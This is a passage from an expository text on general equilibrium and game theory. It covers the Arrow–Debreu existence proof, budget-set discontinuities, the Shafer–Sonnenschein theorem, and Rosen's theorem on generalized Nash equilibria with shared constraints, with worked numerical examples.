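$$A_i = \Big\{x_i \in X_i : \ p \cdot x_i \le p \cdot \omega_i + \max\Big[0,\ \sum_j \theta_{ij}\, p \cdot y_j\Big]\Big\}.$$

The right side is the value of her stock plus her dividends. Without the maximum, a firm's loss-making plan could leave its owner unable to afford any bundle, so her feasible response set would be empty. The maximum has no effect in equilibrium, because a firm can always produce nothing and earn 0.

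A competitive equilibrium consists of prices, bundles and production plans such that every firm maximizes its profit, every consumer maximizes her utility within her budget, no commodity is in excess demand, and any commodity in excess supply has a price of zero. In the game, the first two requirements follow from the equilibrium conditions of the firms and consumers, while the other two depend on the market participant.

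### Why the markets clear

Let stars mark the equilibrium values. Arrow and Debreu assume that for every bundle there is a better one, and that moving part of the way towards a better bundle is already an improvement. A consumer with money left over could therefore always improve her position, so in equilibrium she spends her whole income. Adding up the budgets of all consumers gives

$$p^* \cdot z^* = 0,$$

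since the shares in each firm add up to 1.

The market participant could have put a price of 1 on commodity $h$ and 0 on everything else, for a payoff of $z_h^*$. Since $p^*$ is a best choice, $z_h^* \le p^* \cdot z^* = 0$. This holds for every $h$, so no commodity is in excess demand. The terms of the sum $p^* \cdot z^*$ are then all zero or negative, and they add up to zero, so each term is zero. A commodity with $z_h^* < 0$ must therefore have $p_h^* = 0$.

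The player who sets prices tries to make excess demand as expensive as possible, and in doing so removes it. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, presents this behaviour as the natural reaction of a price-setting agency, which makes scarce goods more expensive. Arrow and Debreu note that if the player adjusted prices gradually, raising them where demand exceeds supply and lowering them where it falls short, the result would be the classical law of supply and demand. They add that they chose the payoff not for this reason but because it makes the argument above work.

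The later model in *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* has no separate price-setter, and each consumer chooses her own price along with her transactions. Without the price-setter, an outcome in which nobody trades is an equilibrium at every combination of prices.

### Reducing the economy to bounded sets

Arrow and Debreu state the convex version of Debreu's theorem as a lemma, but they cannot apply it directly because $X_i$ and $Y_j$ may be unbounded. So they first restrict attention to attainable choices. A bundle or production plan is attainable if the other bundles and plans in the economy can be chosen so that no good is in excess demand.

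The attainable production plans are bounded. If they could grow without limit, we could divide them all by the length of the longest one. The shortened plans would still be feasible, because each $Y_j$ is convex and contains 0, while the initial stocks, divided by the same number, would shrink to zero. In the limit, the firms would together use no net inputs, although at least one of them would have a plan of length 1. Arrow and Debreu assume that there is no output without input, so the plans would have to add up to zero, and one firm would exactly reverse what the others did. They rule this out by assuming that production is irreversible. Since production is bounded, attainable consumption is bounded too.

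The proof now restricts choices to a cube whose interior contains all attainable choices. The lemma gives an equilibrium of this smaller game, provided the budget sets vary suitably with prices. The budgets imply $p^* \cdot z^* \le 0$, and the market participant's choice then implies $z^* \le 0$, so all the equilibrium choices are attainable and lie inside the cube. If a consumer could afford a better bundle outside the cube, she could take a small step towards it, staying inside the cube and within her budget, and be better off, which contradicts equilibrium. The same argument applies to firms, so the equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the original economy.

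### Two goods and two consumers

Suppose there are no firms. Consumer 1 owns one unit of good 1, consumer 2 owns one unit of good 2, and both have utility $\sqrt{ab}$ from $a$ units of good 1 and $b$ units of good 2. Let $p$ be the price of good 1 and $1-p$ the price of good 2.

With this utility a consumer spends half her income on each good. Consumer 1 has income $p$ and consumer 2 has income $1-p$, so for $0 < p < 1$ they demand

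$$\text{consumer 1: } \left(\frac12,\ \frac{p}{2(1-p)}\right), \qquad \text{consumer 2: } \left(\frac{1-p}{2p},\ \frac12\right).$$

Subtracting the one unit of each good that exists gives the excess demands

$$z_1 = \frac{1-2p}{2p}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{2p-1}{2(1-p)}.$$

Both are zero only at $p = 1/2$. At equal prices each consumer sells half of what she owns and ends up with half a unit of each good. The market participant's payoff is then 0 whatever the prices, so $p = 1/2$ is one of many best choices.

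At $p = 1/4$, the excess demands are $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1/3$, so the market participant's best response is to raise the price of good 1 to 1, which makes good 2 free. If the consumers and the market participant took turns responding, with consumption limited to a large cube, good 2 would then be in excess demand and its price would jump to 1. The price of good 1 would then jump back to 1, and the prices would never settle, although an equilibrium exists. Arrow and Debreu do not study whether their equilibrium is stable or unique.

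### Where the budget set jumps

At $p = 0$, consumer 1 has no income, but good 1 is free, so she can take two units of it, the bundle $(2,0)$. At any positive $p$, however small, her income is $p$ and she can afford at most one unit of good 1, which rules out $(2,0)$ and all bundles near it. Her feasible response set is therefore not lower semicontinuous at $p = 0$, and the lemma does not apply.

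In this economy, consumer 1's best attainable payoff is continuous despite the jump, because she gains nothing from good 1 without good 2. For small positive $p$ her best attainable utility is $\frac12\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which tends to 0 as $p$ does, and at $p = 0$ it is also 0. Debreu's 1952 theorem requires only this continuity, so it covers the game inside the cube even though the lemma does not.

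With other preferences, the same kind of jump can leave the economy without an equilibrium. Border (2000), in *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium*, gives consumer 1 the endowment $(1,0)$ and utility $a + b$, and consumer 2 the endowment $(2,1)$ and utility $\min\{a,b\}$. Consumer 2 has income $2p + (1-p) = 1+p$ and wants equal amounts of both goods, so she demands $1+p$ units of each. Only one unit of good 2 exists, which rules out every $p > 0$. At $p = 0$, consumer 2 needs only one unit of good 1 and leaves two for consumer 1, but good 1 is free and consumer 1 wants an unlimited amount. At any small positive price, consumer 1 can afford only one unit of good 1. Her demand therefore jumps from one unit to infinity as the price falls to zero, and never equals the two units that would clear the market.

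Arrow and Debreu's first theorem rules out such jumps with an assumption on endowments. Each consumer must be able to choose some bundle $x_i'$ in $X_i$ that leaves her with a positive amount of every commodity to sell. Since at least one price is always positive, what she has left is worth something, so $x_i'$ costs strictly less than her income.

This is enough for lower semicontinuity. A bundle $x_i$ that costs less than her income stays affordable when prices change slightly. If $x_i$ uses up her whole income, it may become too expensive, but the mixture $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_i'$ with $\lambda$ a little below 1 is still affordable. As the change in prices shrinks to zero, $\lambda$ can rise to 1, and the mixtures converge to $x_i$.

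If the endowments in the economy with utility $\sqrt{ab}$ are changed to $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, consumer 1 has an income of 0.1 from her good 2 even when good 1 is free. She can still afford the bundle $(2,0)$ when good 1 has a positive price $p$, as long as $2p \le 0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, or $p \le 1/12$. Equal prices still clear the market.

### Labour in place of endowments

Arrow and Debreu call their assumption "clearly unrealistic", since hardly anyone owns some of everything. But they think it reflects an important requirement, that everyone must have an asset or a kind of labour that commands a positive price in equilibrium. Their second theorem requires only that each person can supply at least one type of productive labour. A type of labour is productive if firms cannot produce it and if using more of it, with no increase in any other input, always makes it possible to produce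 more of some good that every consumer always wants more of. The theorem also requires that at least one such good and one such type of labour exist, and that the economy as a whole can achieve a surplus of every commodity at once.

The proof sets a small minimum wage $\varepsilon$ for every type of productive labour. Everyone then has something valuable to sell, and the earlier argument gives an equilibrium. If for some $\varepsilon$ all these wages are above the minimum, the minimum does not matter and the equilibrium is competitive. Otherwise, some productive labour is free in the limit as $\varepsilon$ falls to 0. Firms could use more of it to make more of a good that everyone wants, so they are not maximizing profit unless that good is also free.

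Suppose it is free. If a consumer could choose a cheaper bundle than the one she has, she could move slightly towards that bundle, add some of the free good, and be better off at lower cost. This is impossible at the limit of the equilibria, so everyone must hold the cheapest bundle in $X_i$. But by assumption the economy could produce a surplus of everything, and at the limit prices such a production plan would earn more than the plans the firms have chosen. This is a contradiction, so the minimum wage cannot bind for every $\varepsilon$.

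The assumption can fail if labour needs other inputs in fixed proportions. Once the available land or machinery is fully in use, more workers add no output. At every positive wage more people may want to work than firms can employ, while at a wage of zero nobody works. Arrow and Debreu connect this case with structural unemployment.

In a variant of the second theorem, it is also enough for each consumer to own a good that everyone always wants more of, so the variant covers exchange without production. The economy with utility $\sqrt{ab}$ still does not qualify, because a consumer who has only one good gains nothing from more of it. Lionel McKenzie later proposed another alternative to the endowment assumption, called irreducibility. According to Border, it holds if every consumer owns some of at least one good and always prefers more of any good.

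### McKenzie's proof

McKenzie independently proved that market equilibria exist. His paper on a model of world trade appeared in *Econometrica* in April 1954, one issue before Arrow and Debreu's. The History of Economic Thought (HET) Website's *Existence of Equilibrium* describes his model as relatively restricted and notes that he applied Kakutani's theorem directly, without a game. All three presented their proofs at a meeting of the Econometric Society in Chicago in December 1952. After McKenzie's talk, Debreu observed that the results were analogous to his own, according to Trinity College Dublin's *History of Fixed Point Theorems in General Equilibrium Theory*.

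As Weintraub (2011) points out in *Retrospectives*, economists nonetheless commonly credit Arrow and Debreu alone. Some now speak of the Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie model. In 1962 Hirofumi Uzawa showed that the existence of market equilibria implies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so the two are equivalent. This equivalence matters for how hard market equilibria are to compute.

### Preferences without a payoff function

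So far every player has had a payoff function, which requires that she can compare any two options and that her preferences are transitive. Shafer and Sonnenschein (1975), in *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences*, drop both requirements. They replace the payoff with a correspondence $P_i$, where $P_i(x)$ contains the strategies that player $i$ strictly prefers to her own strategy $x_i$ when the others play $x_{-i}$. A profile $x^*$ is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$, $x_i^*$ is allowed and no allowed strategy belongs to $P_i(x^*)$.

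*Proof of the Shafer–Sonnenschein theorem* (Campbell, 1987) states the conditions. The strategy sets and feasible response sets are as in the convex version of Debreu's theorem. The graph of $P_i$ must be open, so that a strict preference still holds after small changes in the strategies. Finally, $x_i$ must not be a weighted average of strategies that player $i$ prefers to it, which means that it must not lie in the convex hull of $P_i(x)$.

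These conditions allow very irregular preferences. In an example from the HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences*, a single player chooses a number in $[0,1]$. If she has $x < 1/2$, she prefers every number above $x + 1/2$, and if she has $x > 1/2$, she prefers every number below $x - 1/2$. She would exchange $1/5$ for $3/4$ and then $3/4$ for $1/5$. She prefers no number to $1/2$, so $1/2$ is an equilibrium.

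If the graph of a player's preferences is not open, she may have no best choice. Suppose she chooses a number in $[0,1]$ and prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, except that she prefers 0 to 1. Then for every number in $[0,1]$ there is another that she prefers. The graph is not open because she prefers 0 to 1 but not to any other number close to 1.

The proof constructs a substitute for the missing payoff. For a profile $x$ and a possible strategy $y_i$, let

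$$h_i(x, y_i) = \text{the distance from } (x, y_i) \text{ to the complement of the graph of } P_i.$$

The complement is closed, so $h_i$ is continuous, positive if player $i$ prefers $y_i$ to $x_i$, and zero otherwise. Let $F_i(x)$ be the set of allowed strategies $y_i$ that maximize $h_i(x, y_i)$. By Berge's theorem $F_i$ has a closed graph, but its values need not be convex, so Shafer and Sonnenschein replace each value with its convex hull. The hulls contain only allowed strategies, because the feasible response sets are convex, and the new map still has a closed graph.

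Kakutani's theorem gives a profile $x^*$ in which every $x_i^*$ lies in the convex hull of $F_i(x^*)$. Suppose player $i$ preferred some allowed strategy to $x_i^*$. Then the maximum of $h_i$ would be positive, and she would prefer every strategy in $F_i(x^*)$ to $x_i^*$. So $x_i^*$ would lie in the convex hull of $P_i(x^*)$, which the conditions forbid. Hence $x^*$ is an equilibrium.

The market participant and the budget constraints work as before, so the theorem also gives competitive equilibria for consumers without utility functions. Andreu Mas-Colell had already proved such a result for markets in 1974, in a paper the HET Website describes as the breakthrough. McKenzie's *The Classical Theorem on Existence of Competitive Equilibrium* (1981) incorporated the change into the standard theorem and also removed the assumption that consumers can survive without trading.

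Yannelis and Prabhakar (1983), in *Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in Linear Topological Spaces*, proved a closely related theorem that allows infinitely many commodities and a countably infinite number of players. It requires only that, for each strategy, the profiles at which player $i$ prefers that strategy to her own form an open set, which is weaker than requiring preferences to have an open graph. The theorem imposes the same kind of condition on the feasible response sets, where it is stronger than lower semicontinuity.

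## Constraints shared by all players: Rosen's theorem and the choice among many equilibria

An equilibrium is easier to guarantee under a shared constraint than in Debreu's general setting. But there are usually many equilibria, and Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2009) note that they often form a continuum. The theory began with Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965), which proved that an equilibrium exists, gave a condition that singles one out, and described an adjustment process that leads to it.

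Take the two flats that share an internet line of capacity 1, and call their tenants players 1 and 2. Their usage must satisfy $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Each would like the whole line, and loses the square of whatever she falls short:

$$u_1(x) = -(x_1 - 1)^2, \qquad u_2(x) = -(x_2 - 1)^2.$$

When player 2 uses $x_2$, player 1 can use at most $1 - x_2$, and she uses all of it because she prefers more, up to 1. The same holds for player 2. So the equilibria are exactly the profiles $(t, 1-t)$ with $t$ in $[0,1]$. Even $(1,0)$ is an equilibrium, because player 2's only allowed choice there is 0.

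### Rosen's existence theorem

Let the set $C$ of allowed joint profiles be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space, and let every payoff $u_i$ be continuous in all strategies and concave in player $i$'s own. Concavity means that a mixture of two strategies earns at least the same mixture of their payoffs. Rosen's theorem states that a generalized Nash equilibrium then exists. (The payoffs must also have values at some profiles outside $C$, because the proof combines one player's strategy from one profile with the others' strategies from another.)

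To prove it, give each player a weight $r_i > 0$. For every $x$ in $C$, let $F(x)$ be the set of profiles $y$ in $C$ that maximize

$$\sum_i r_i\, u_i(y_i, x_{-i}).$$

Each term evaluates a new strategy for player $i$ while the others stay at $x$, but the new strategies must together form a profile in $C$.

The maximization is always over the same compact set $C$, so $F(x)$ is never empty and, by Berge's theorem, $F$ has a closed graph. The sum is concave in $y$ because each term is concave in its own part of $y$, so $F(x)$ is convex. Kakutani's theorem then gives some $x^*$ in $C$ with $x^* \in F(x^*)$.

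Suppose $x^*$ were not an equilibrium. Then some player $i$ would have a strategy $y_i$ with $(y_i, x_{-i}^*) \in C$ and a higher payoff. Switching to this profile would increase the $i$-th term of the sum and leave the others unchanged. That contradicts the choice of $x^*$ as a maximizer, so $x^*$ is an equilibrium.

For the two tenants the sum is $-r_1(y_1-1)^2 - r_2(y_2-1)^2$, which does not depend on $x$. Its maximum over $C$ lies on the line $y_1 + y_2 = 1$, at the point where $r_1(1-t) = r_2 t$. So the weights select the equilibrium with

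$$t = \frac{r_1}{r_1 + r_2}.$$

Quasiconcave payoffs suffice for the convex version of Debreu's theorem but not for this argument. If the tenants had payoffs $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, each payoff would be quasiconcave on $[0,1]$. But with equal weights, the only maximizers of $y_1^2 + y_2^2$ over $C$ would be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $F(x)$ would not be convex.

Debreu's theorem requires every player to have an allowed response to whatever the others might choose, but Rosen's does not. Suppose three tenants share the line, and each could use all of it if the others used nothing. If tenants 2 and 3 both choose 1, tenant 1 has no allowed choice, not even 0. Rosen's proof still works because it considers only profiles $x$ in $C$, where each player $i$ has at least one allowed strategy, namely $x_i$.

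Lower semicontinuity is also unnecessary. Let players 2 and 3 choose the coordinates of a point in the unit disc, and let player 1 choose a height. Let $C$ be the convex hull of the disc at height 0 and the point at height 1 above $(1,0)$. At $(1,0)$ player 1 can choose any height from 0 to 1, but at every other point on the disc's edge, however close to $(1,0)$, she can choose only 0. Lower semicontinuity therefore fails at $(1,0)$, although $C$ is convex. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, note that in finite dimensions a convex graph rules out such failures in the interior of the set of rivals' choices that leave a player at least one option. In infinite dimensions that set may have no interior.

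The theorem also follows from the existence theorem for ordinary games. Suppose two fictitious players each choose a profile in $C$. One chooses $y$ to maximize the weighted sum above, and the other chooses $x$ to be as close as possible to $y$. Neither restricts the other's options, and both payoffs are continuous and concave in the player's own choice, so an ordinary equilibrium exists. At this equilibrium $x = y$, so $x$ is a fixed point of $F$. Calderón likewise reduces Rosen's game to an ordinary one and deduces the theorem from Arrow and Debreu's result.

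### Shadow prices

A player's shadow price for a constraint is the rate at which her best payoff would rise if the limit were slightly looser for her alone. At $(t, 1-t)$, with $t$ strictly between 0 and 1, the two shadow prices are the slopes of the payoffs:

$$\lambda_1 = 2(1-t), \qquad \lambda_2 = 2t.$$

At $(3/4, 1/4)$, for example, a little more capacity is worth $1/2$ per unit to player 1 and $3/2$ to player 2.

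Rosen called an equilibrium normalised if, for each shared constraint, the product of weight and shadow price is the same for every player, so that $r_1\lambda_1 = r_2\lambda_2 = \dots = r_n\lambda_n$. A player with a larger weight therefore has a lower shadow price. In the example, the condition again gives $r_1(1-t) = r_2 t$, the equilibrium that the proof selected. Weights of 3 and 1 give $(3/4, 1/4)$. Positive weights can produce every equilibrium except $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, because at these two the tenant who has the whole line has a shadow price of 0, while the other's is at least 2.

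With equal weights, all players face the same shadow price, and the equilibrium is called variational. In the example it is $(1/2, 1/2)$, with a shadow price of 1 for both players.

### The variational inequality

The name comes from a condition that uses the slopes of the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs are differentiable, and write $\nabla_i u_i$ for the gradient of $u_i$ with respect to player $i$'s own strategy. The variational inequality asks for a profile $x^*$ in $C$ such that

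$$\sum_i \nabla_i u_i(x^*) \cdot (y_i - x_i^*) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } y \in C.$$

Every solution is an equilibrium. Choose a $y$ that differs from $x^*$ only in player $i$'s strategy. All other terms disappear, leaving $\nabla_i u_i(x^*) \cdot (y_i - x_i^*) \le 0$. Since a concave function lies below its tangents,

$$u_i(y_i, x_{-i}^*) \le u_i(x^*) + \nabla_i u_i(x^*) \cdot (y_i - x_i^*) \le u_i(x^*).$$

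To see that the shadow prices are equal, describe $C$ by inequalities $g_j(x) \le 0$, where each $g_j$ is convex and differentiable and at least one profile satisfies them all strictly. The variational inequality means that $x^*$ maximizes the linear function $\sum_i \nabla_i u_i(x^*) \cdot y_i$ over $C$. By the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for such a problem, this holds exactly when there are numbers $\lambda_j \ge 0$, with $\lambda_j = 0$ for every constraint that does not bind, such that

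$$\nabla_i u_i(x^*) = \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla_i g_j(x^*) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

For a single $i$, this is the first-order condition of player $i$'s own problem, with the $\lambda_j$ as her shadow prices. The same $\lambda_j$ appear for every player. Conversely, if every player's condition holds with the same shadow prices, the conditions together give the system above, so $x^*$ solves the variational inequality.

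If we multiply each gradient by $r_i$, the same argument gives shadow prices $\lambda_j / r_i$, so the solutions are the normalised equilibria with weights $r$. They are also the fixed points in Rosen's proof, because a differentiable concave function reaches its maximum over $C$ exactly where no direction into $C$ increases it to first order. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) records this equivalence for equal weights. If $C$ is compact, a normalised equilibrium therefore exists for every choice of positive weights.

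At the profile $(t, 1-t)$ the inequality for the two tenants reads

$$2(1-t)(y_1 - t) + 2t(y_2 - 1 + t) \le 0.$$

Trying $y = (1,0)$ gives $2(1-t)(1-2t) \le 0$, so $t \ge 1/2$. Trying $y = (0,1)$ gives $2t(2t-1) \le 0$, so $t \le 1/2$. Only $t = 1/2$ satisfies both. The left side is then $y_1 + y_2 - 1$, which is never positive on $C$.

The other equilibria fail because the variational inequality must also hold for joint changes, such as moving some capacity from one tenant to the other. At $(3/4, 1/4)$, a small transfer to player 2 would gain her three times what player 1 loses. Neither tenant can make that transfer alone, so the profile is still a generalized equilibrium. The corresponding condition for all generalized equilibria is the quasi-variational inequality, which has the same left side but lets $y$ range over profiles in which each $y_i$ is feasible given $x_{-i}^*$. At $(t,1-t)$,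 these are the profiles with $y_1 \le t$ and $y_2 \le 1-t$. Both terms on the left side are then zero or negative, so every $t$ satisfies the inequality.

Harker proved in 1991 that under certain conditions a solution of a suitable variational inequality also solves a quasi-variational one. *Revisiting Generalized Nash Games and Variational Inequalities* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2012) found that in most settings these conditions are impossible to satisfy when the result is applied in the natural way. The result does cover all games with shared constraints when it is applied indirectly.

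Some games have a potential, a single function whose slope in each player's strategy equals the slope of that player's payoff. According to *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020), maximizing a potential over a convex shared constraint gives a variational equilibrium. For the two tenants, the potential is the sum of their payoffs, and its maximum over $C$ is at $(1/2, 1/2)$.

### When the weights determine the equilibrium

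Rosen's condition for uniqueness is diagonal strict concavity. For given weights $r$, it requires that for all distinct profiles $x$ and $y$ in $C$,

$$\sum_i r_i \big(\nabla_i u_i(x) - \nabla_i u_i(y)\big) \cdot (x_i - y_i) < 0.$$

This condition is strict concavity when there is one player, and with several players it also limits how strongly one player's strategy can affect the slope of another's payoff.

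Suppose $x$ and $y$ were two different normalised equilibria for the same weights. Apply the weighted variational inequality at $x$ with $y$ as the alternative, and at $y$ with $x$ as the alternative:

$$\sum_i r_i \nabla_i u_i(x) \cdot (y_i - x_i) \le 0, \qquad \sum_i r_i \nabla_i u_i(y) \cdot (x_i - y_i) \le 0.$$

Adding the two shows that the sum in Rosen's condition is at least zero, a contradiction.

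A game can have several equilibria even if each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own strategy. Suppose two players each choose a number from $[0,1]$, with no shared constraint, and their payoffs are $-\tfrac12 x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2$ and $-\tfrac12 x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2$. Each player's best response is twice the other's number, or 1 if that is smaller, so both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are equilibria.

For the two tenants, the sum in Rosen's condition is $-2r_1(x_1-y_1)^2 - 2r_2(x_2-y_2)^2$, which is negative for all positive weights. Each choice of weights therefore selects exactly one equilibrium, although the game has infinitely many. Under a shared constraint, fixing the weights is necessary for Rosen's claim, in his abstract, of "a unique equilibrium point for every strictly concave game" to be true. When each player has her own fixed strategy set, the variational inequality splits into one condition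 per player. Multiplying a player's condition by her weight doesn't change its solutions, so the equilibrium is unique regardless of the weights.

Bongarti and Hintermüller extend Rosen's uniqueness condition to infinite-dimensional games and treat the choice of weights as a way to select an equilibrium. Raising one player's weight moves her strategy in a direction that benefits her, just as $t$ rises with $r_1$ in the example.

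### Which equilibrium to expect

Applied researchers often look only for variational equilibria. Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026), in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, call them economically meaningful because all players face the same shadow price. Another reason is that a variational inequality over a fixed set is usually easier to solve than a quasi-variational one.

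Kulkarni (2019), in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, makes the economic argument by treating shadow prices as charges an administrator levies for using the resource. If the administrator charges both players 1 per unit, player 1 maximizes $-(x_1-1)^2 - x_1$ and chooses $1/2$, as does player 2. To bring about $(3/4, 1/4)$, the administrator would have to charge player 1 $1/2$ per unit and player 2 $3/2$. An administrator who cannot tell the players apart must charge them the same price, and so can bring about only the variational equilibrium.

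This argument is useful to a regulator, since the right charge keeps total use within the limit without individual quotas. Krawczyk (2007) considers such cases in *Numerical solutions to coupled-constraint (or generalised Nash) equilibrium problems*, including pollution control and power lines with limited capacity. But a regulator who knows the players can charge them different prices. Rosen's weights then describe a pricing policy in which player $i$ pays a price proportional to $1/r_i$.

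Trade can also equalize the shadow prices. At $(3/4, 1/4)$, player 2 would buy a little capacity at a price of 1, and player 1 would sell it. *Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market Analysis* (2018) associates variational equilibria with complete markets. It treats unequal shadow prices as price gaps that persist where nobody can profit by buying from one agent and selling to another. In markets without this arbitrage, the non-variational equilibria are the ones worth studying.

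Without a charge or a market, the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect a single price. Neither player can gain by an allowed change at $(3/4, 1/4)$, just as at $(1/2, 1/2)$. If player 1 moved in earlier and already uses three quarters of the line, player 2 cannot force her to give any of it up.

The variational equilibrium also depends on how one measures payoffs. Doubling player 1's payoff changes none of her choices, so all the generalized equilibria remain. But it doubles her shadow price to $4(1-t)$, which now equals player 2's price at $t = 2/3$ instead of $1/2$. Bongarti and Hintermüller describe this dependence for shared constraints in general. The dependence is harmless if payoffs are amounts of money, but if they only represent each player's preferences, a "common" price has no clear meaning.

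Efficiency is a reason to choose the variational equilibrium only in some games. Kulkarni shows that it maximizes the sum of utilities when each player cares only about her own share, and that it then coincides with a competitive equilibrium. Other generalized equilibria can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the maximum. If players also care about each other's shares, the variational equilibrium can do just as badly. In a two-player case of his example, again with one unit to share, player 1 has utility $0.01x_1$ and player 2 has utility $x_1 + 0.02x_2$. Player 2 values her own share twice as much as player 1 values hers, so the variational equilibrium gives player 2 everything, for a total utility of 0.02. Giving everything to player 1 would yield a total of 1.01, of which 1 is player 2's utility.

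A game can have generalized equilibria but no variational equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose a number and prefer larger ones, the shared constraint is $x_1 = x_2$, and there is no upper limit. Every profile $(s,s)$ is a generalized equilibrium, because each player's only feasible choice is to match the other. None is variational, because both players would gain by increasing their numbers together. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium*, give sufficient conditions under which the existence of any generalized equilibrium implies that of a variational one. They call the variational equilibrium a refinement only when this implication holds. Their result does not show that players will reach a variational equilibrium.

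### Can players know what they are allowed to do?

Ichiishi's objection that an abstract economy is not a game applies fully when players move simultaneously. Suppose player 1 expects $(3/4, 1/4)$ and player 2 expects $(1/4, 3/4)$. Both then choose $3/4$ and together demand one and a half times the capacity of the line. The rules forbid this profile, and the model does not specify what happens if it occurs, whereas an ordinary game with several equilibria assigns payoffs, though possibly low ones, to any profile that results from such a misunderstanding.

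Kulkarni assumes that players move simultaneously, without communication or an administrator, and calls this "a somewhat extreme *anarchy*". He assumes they know the resource is finite, but a player who knows this still does not know how much the others will leave her. The argument for a single price is also weaker here, because nobody is there to charge it. It rests only on his observation that at a variational equilibrium players behave as if a seller had fixed a price.

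Another option is to leave the shared constraint out of the game. The 2009 paper by Kulkarni and Shanbhag proposes this for limits imposed from outside. Its "constrained Nash equilibrium" is an equilibrium of the unconstrained game that also satisfies the limit. The two tenants have no such equilibrium, because without the limit both would choose 1 and violate it.

*Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint* (Braouezec and Kiani, 2021) justifies shared constraints by binding agreements. It starts from player-specific constraints and lets $K$ be the set of profiles that satisfy all of them. The players then agree to stay in $K$, so each also respects the others' constraints. Every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because it already lies in $K$ and the agreement only removes possible deviations.

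The agreement can also create equilibria where there were none. In one application, a country must limit its own emissions plus the effect of its neighbour's. Suppose country 1 must satisfy $x_1 + 2x_2 \le 1$, country 2 may emit up to 1, and both want to emit as much as possible. Country 2 then emits 1, and country 1 cannot meet its limit even with zero emissions, so there is no equilibrium. If country 2 agrees to respect country 1's limit as well, every allowed profile with $x_1 + 2x_2 = 1$ is an equilibrium.

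Braouezec and Kiani attribute the agreement to communication before play, which they do not model. But players who can commit to staying in $K$ could also commit to one particular profile in it, so the theory would need to explain why they agree on the limit but not on the shares.

Penalties turn the model into an ordinary game without requiring the tenants to agree on anything. Each tenant chooses freely from $[0,1]$ and pays a fine of $\rho$ for every unit by which total use exceeds 1, so every profile has definite payoffs. Player 1 stops at the limit if the fine is at least as large as her marginal gain there, and otherwise continues until $2(1-x_1) = \rho$. For $\rho \le 2$, her best response is therefore the larger of $1 - x_2$ and $1 - \rho/2$, and player 2's is analogous.

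With $\rho = 2$ or more, the equilibria of this ordinary game are exactly the profiles $(t, 1-t)$. With $\rho = 3/2$, only those with $t$ between $1/4$ and $3/4$ remain, and with $\rho = 1$, only $(1/2, 1/2)$ does. If $\rho < 1$, both tenants choose $1 - \rho/2$ and exceed the capacity. In this example, the lowest uniform fine that enforces the limit also selects the variational equilibrium, while a fine of 2 or more does not narrow the set of equilibria. For other games, Harwood and Papageorgiou (2025) note in *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* that a finite penalty that reproduces the constraint exactly typically requires convexity.

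An equilibrium can also be a rest point of gradual adjustment. The tenants then do not need to predict each other's choices, because each can see how much capacity is free at any moment. In Rosen's process, every player moves in the direction that increases her own payoff fastest, at a speed proportional to $r_i$, and a projection keeps the profile inside $C$. Once the line is full, the two tenants move along it according to

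$$\frac{dt}{d\tau} = r_1(1-t) - r_2 t,$$

where $\tau$ is time. They come to rest at $t = r_1/(r_1+r_2)$, so the weights act as speeds of adjustment.

Once the line is full, however, one tenant's share can grow only if the other's shrinks, and no tenant would voluntarily reduce her own use, so the projection reduces it for her. Flam and Ruszczynski (2008), in *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, acknowledge that even fairly decentralized procedures need repeated coordination to enforce the coupling constraint. If nobody can make a tenant reduce her use, adjustment stops as soon as the line is full. With equal speeds, tenants who start from $(3/5, 0)$ stop at $(5/7, 2/7)$, and those who start from $(0,0)$ stop at $(1/2, 1/2)$. Every equilibrium is then a rest point, and the one the tenants reach depends on where they started.

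## When no equilibrium exists, and which conditions can be weakened

A game that breaks just one condition of an existence theorem may have no equilibrium. For most conditions in the convex version of Debreu's theorem, a game in which two players each choose a number in $[0,1]$ is enough to show this.

### Options that vanish suddenly

Suppose player 1 wants $x_1$ to be as large as possible, and her options depend on $x_2$:

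$$A_1(x_2) = \begin{cases} [0,1] & \text{if } x_2 \le 1/2, \\ \{0\} & \text{if } x_2 > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

Player 2 may choose anything and wants to match player 1, with payoff $-(x_2 - x_1)^2$. If $x_2 \le 1/2$, player 1 chooses 1, and player 2 then wants to move to 1. If $x_2 > 1/2$, player 1 must choose 0, and player 2 then wants to move to 0, so the game has no equilibrium.

The payoffs are continuous and concave, and $A_1$ has a closed graph and nonempty convex values. Only lower semicontinuity fails. In terms of Debreu's original conditions, the failure is that player 1's best attainable payoff drops from 1 to 0 as $x_2$ passes $1/2$.

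If player 1's options shrink quickly but continuously, an equilibrium exists again. For example, if player 1's upper limit falls linearly from 1 at $x_2 = 0.5$ to 0 at $x_2 = 0.6$, both players choose $6/11$ in equilibrium, the point where the limit equals $x_2$. As the fall gets steeper, the equilibrium moves towards $(1/2, 1/2)$. But $(1/2, 1/2)$ is not an equilibrium of the game with the jump, because player 1 can do better there by switching to 1.

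The closed-graph condition is also necessary. If player 1 already loses her options at $x_2 = 1/2$, her constraint is lower semicontinuous but its graph is not closed, and the game has no equilibrium for the same reason as before.

### Players with no allowed response

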